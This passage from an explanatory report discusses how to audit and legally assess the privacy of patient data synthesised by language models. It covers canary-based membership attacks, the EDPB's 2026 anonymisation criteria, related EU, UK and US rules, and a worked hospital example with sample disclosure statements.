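A partner who has only the finished table can't send the model crafted questions, so the *ContextLeak* results don't measure what that partner could learn. To measure that, the hospital can keep the coin toss but generate a complete table after each toss and have an attack score the canary from the table alone. At 32 rows per call, a 200-row table takes seven calls, so 100 tables take 700 calls.

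Tests by Meeus and colleagues suggest that a string of 64 random digits would be a poor canary here, and that a plausible patient with an unusual combination of values would be better. Each canary must also replace a real patient in the prompt or be added as an extra one, so a hospital can plant only a few at a time. When auditing a fine-tuned model, it is possible to plant thousands in one training run, as Mitchell and colleagues did.

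Evidence from audits of DP synthetic text is still limited. Tang and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues each reported attacks that did little better than chance, but neither used planted canaries with questions or scores tuned to find them. The few *SynBench* results above the proven limit were most likely due to chance. Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025) separately audited DP in-context learning, but their audit, like *ContextLeak*, concerns private prompts. For a released DP table, the proof and a check of the code are therefore better evidence than any attack published so far.

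### The legal tests in the European Union

*Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identifying data as legal rather than technical. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous data. It has no separate category for synthetic data, so a hospital has to show that its particular synthetic table is anonymous.

Since 2014, European regulators have asked whether someone could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about that person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) revise these tests. The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Its new criteria are:

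- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of values that relates to a single person.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect a record with information about the same person from elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect that person and that isn't general knowledge.

Data that pass all three count as anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the hospital has to investigate further.

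The third criterion fits synthetic data best, and the EDPB mentions synthetic data when discussing it. The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference depends on a person's record by producing the data with and without that record and checking whether the inference works equally well. If it does, the inference comes from knowledge about the population. The same comparison defines differential privacy, and running it takes little compute with in-context generation. However, the EDPB doesn't set an epsilon. It allows some chance of identification, provided that chance is insignificant in practice.

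The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so good protection on average isn't enough. A successful attack on a single person can be enough to fail, but only if the attacker can tell that the answer is right. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers salaries for a large organisation and gets only one right, with no way to tell which, so the attack doesn't count as effective. This is a legal reason to look at the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which measures confident identifications.

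Revealing that someone is in a dataset can also breach their privacy. The EDPB gives the example of an apparently anonymous dataset about a rowing club that reveals that Alex is a member. If a table includes only people with one rare disease, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis.

### Who holds the data

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. The ruling may help a hospital that sends a table to a secure research institute that has no way to identify the patients. It helps much less with public release, because neighbours, colleagues and journalists can compare the table with what they already know.

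The judgment also leaves the prompt subject to data protection law. If a company runs the language model on the hospital's behalf, the EDPB says to assess the data from the hospital's point of view. Rows without names are still personal data for the company, because the hospital can identify the patients. Making the synthetic table also counts as processing personal data and needs a legal basis, even if the result is anonymous.

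A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical protection, but the EDPB gives it less weight than a legal prohibition. The EDPB also tells organisations to keep records of their tests and not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people remain identifiable.

The public consultation on these draft guidelines ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version will replace the 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Organisations that assessed their data under the 2014 opinion before the new guidelines don't have to repeat the assessment, though the EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice.

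The definition of personal data could still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would make the definition depend on whether a specific organisation can identify someone. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that this would narrow the definition further than the court had. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that it keeps the existing definition. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the existing definition still applied in early December 2026.

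### Whether any official test accepts the absence of training

Among these authorities' publications, the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, on AI models, comes closest to addressing the question. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from the model, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. A hospital that uses in-context generation creates no such model, so it avoids that particular assessment, but it still has to assess the synthetic table.

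The UK's Information Commissioner's Office recommends considering whether a "motivated intruder", a competent and determined person with no special prior knowledge, could identify someone. In its guidance on synthetic data, it also asks organisations to consider whether anyone could infer the original personal data from the synthetic version.

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify health data. A hospital can remove 18 types of identifier, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Otherwise, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", and document the methods and results. The law doesn't define "very small" numerically or list accepted techniques. An expert could consider a DP proof or the results of an attack, but knowing that nobody trained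 a model on the records would help little, because it doesn't show what the table reveals.

Special Publication 800-226, from the US standards agency NIST, gives guidance for evaluating differential privacy (DP) guarantees, which ordinary in-context generation does not have. It is not a legal test or a certificate. Evaluators who follow it check epsilon and the protected unit, as well as the underlying software, access controls and data collection, because a small epsilon gives little protection if an intruder can read the original file.

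None of these authorities considers it sufficient that a model wasn't trained on the records, though they don't require differential privacy either. The blog post *Anonymisation After SRB* observes that the EDPB's draft has no guidance on when to use differential privacy.

### A hospital with 200 patients

Suppose a hospital has one table row and one letter for each of 200 patients with the same rare disease, and a university wants data to study. The hospital could truthfully say "We trained no model on patient data" about every option below, so it needs a more informative claim for each.

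The safest option is to use no patient data. A model invents records from textbooks and published averages. The university can test software with them but can't learn anything about these patients. The hospital also has to resist comparing the results with its real records and keeping the best matches. It could then publish this:

> A language model invented these records from published information about the disease. We did not use our patients' records to write, select or check them.

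The hospital can use differential privacy to add a few real facts. It chooses five yes-or-no questions before looking at the data, such as whether a patient has had surgery, and adds Laplace noise to the five counts at a total of ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 7 patients, or 3.5% of the 200 patients, so common features remain visible. A model then writes a table from the noisy counts and public information.

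The differential privacy guarantee should cover replacing one patient's record with another's. If it covered adding or removing a patient instead, publishing the exact total of 200 would violate it. The noise is the same for both versions, because either change alters each yes-or-no count by at most 1.

> A language model wrote this table from public information and five noisy counts of our 200 patients. The counts satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0 for the replacement of one patient's record. Other patterns in the table are not evidence about our patients.

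If the university needs letters, one round of Private Evolution might help. With 200 letters and ten candidates, the average candidate gets 20 votes, and the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 7. A type of letter that matches 60 patients would almost certainly be kept, but after noise is added, one that matches eight could easily score below a candidate that matches nobody. The hospital would get a few common types of letter, and the most unusual patients would probably not be represented.

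> A language model wrote these letters without seeing any real ones. To choose among its drafts, we counted how many patients' letters each draft matched best and added noise to the counts. This selection is differentially private, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for replacing one patient's letter.

DP inference at a higher epsilon could preserve more detail. With batches of seven, InvisibleInk would produce 28 letters from the 200. At ε = 10, the proven protection is too weak to justify public release by itself, so the hospital should run attacks first and share the letters only with recipients it trusts. DP-SGD isn't a serious option with so few records.

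> A language model that we run ourselves wrote these 28 letters from our patients' letters. They satisfy differential privacy with ε = 10 and δ = 0.000001 for each patient's letter, which is a weak guarantee. We share them only with approved researchers.

Ordinary in-context generation would give the university the most realistic table. The hospital should run the model itself, put a random 100 patients in the prompts and hold out the other 100 for testing. If it releases a table, it should release the one it tested, not a new one made from all 200 patients. Suppose the strongest of five attacks correctly identifies 6 of the 100 patients in the prompts and wrongly picks 1 of the held-out patients. This result could be chance, but it could also mean that a few patients are badly exposed, so the hospital shouldn't publish the table and should treat it as personal data.

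> A language model generated this table from prompts containing 100 patients' real records. The table has no formal privacy guarantee. The strongest of five attacks identified 6 of those patients and wrongly picked 1 of 100 others, and a better attack might identify more. We share the table only inside a secure research environment.

For most universities, a better plan is for the hospital to share the table made from noisy counts and offer to run researchers' code on the real records, as Ito and colleagues did with student data. The university gets findings it can rely on without receiving any real patient's record. The exact results have no DP guarantee, so the hospital has to refuse requests whose results depend heavily on one person or would reveal someone when compared with an earlier answer.

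> Researchers can develop their analyses on a synthetic table and ask us to run them on the real records. Our staff check every result for information about individual patients before we release it. These results are exact, and the table's differential privacy guarantee does not cover them.
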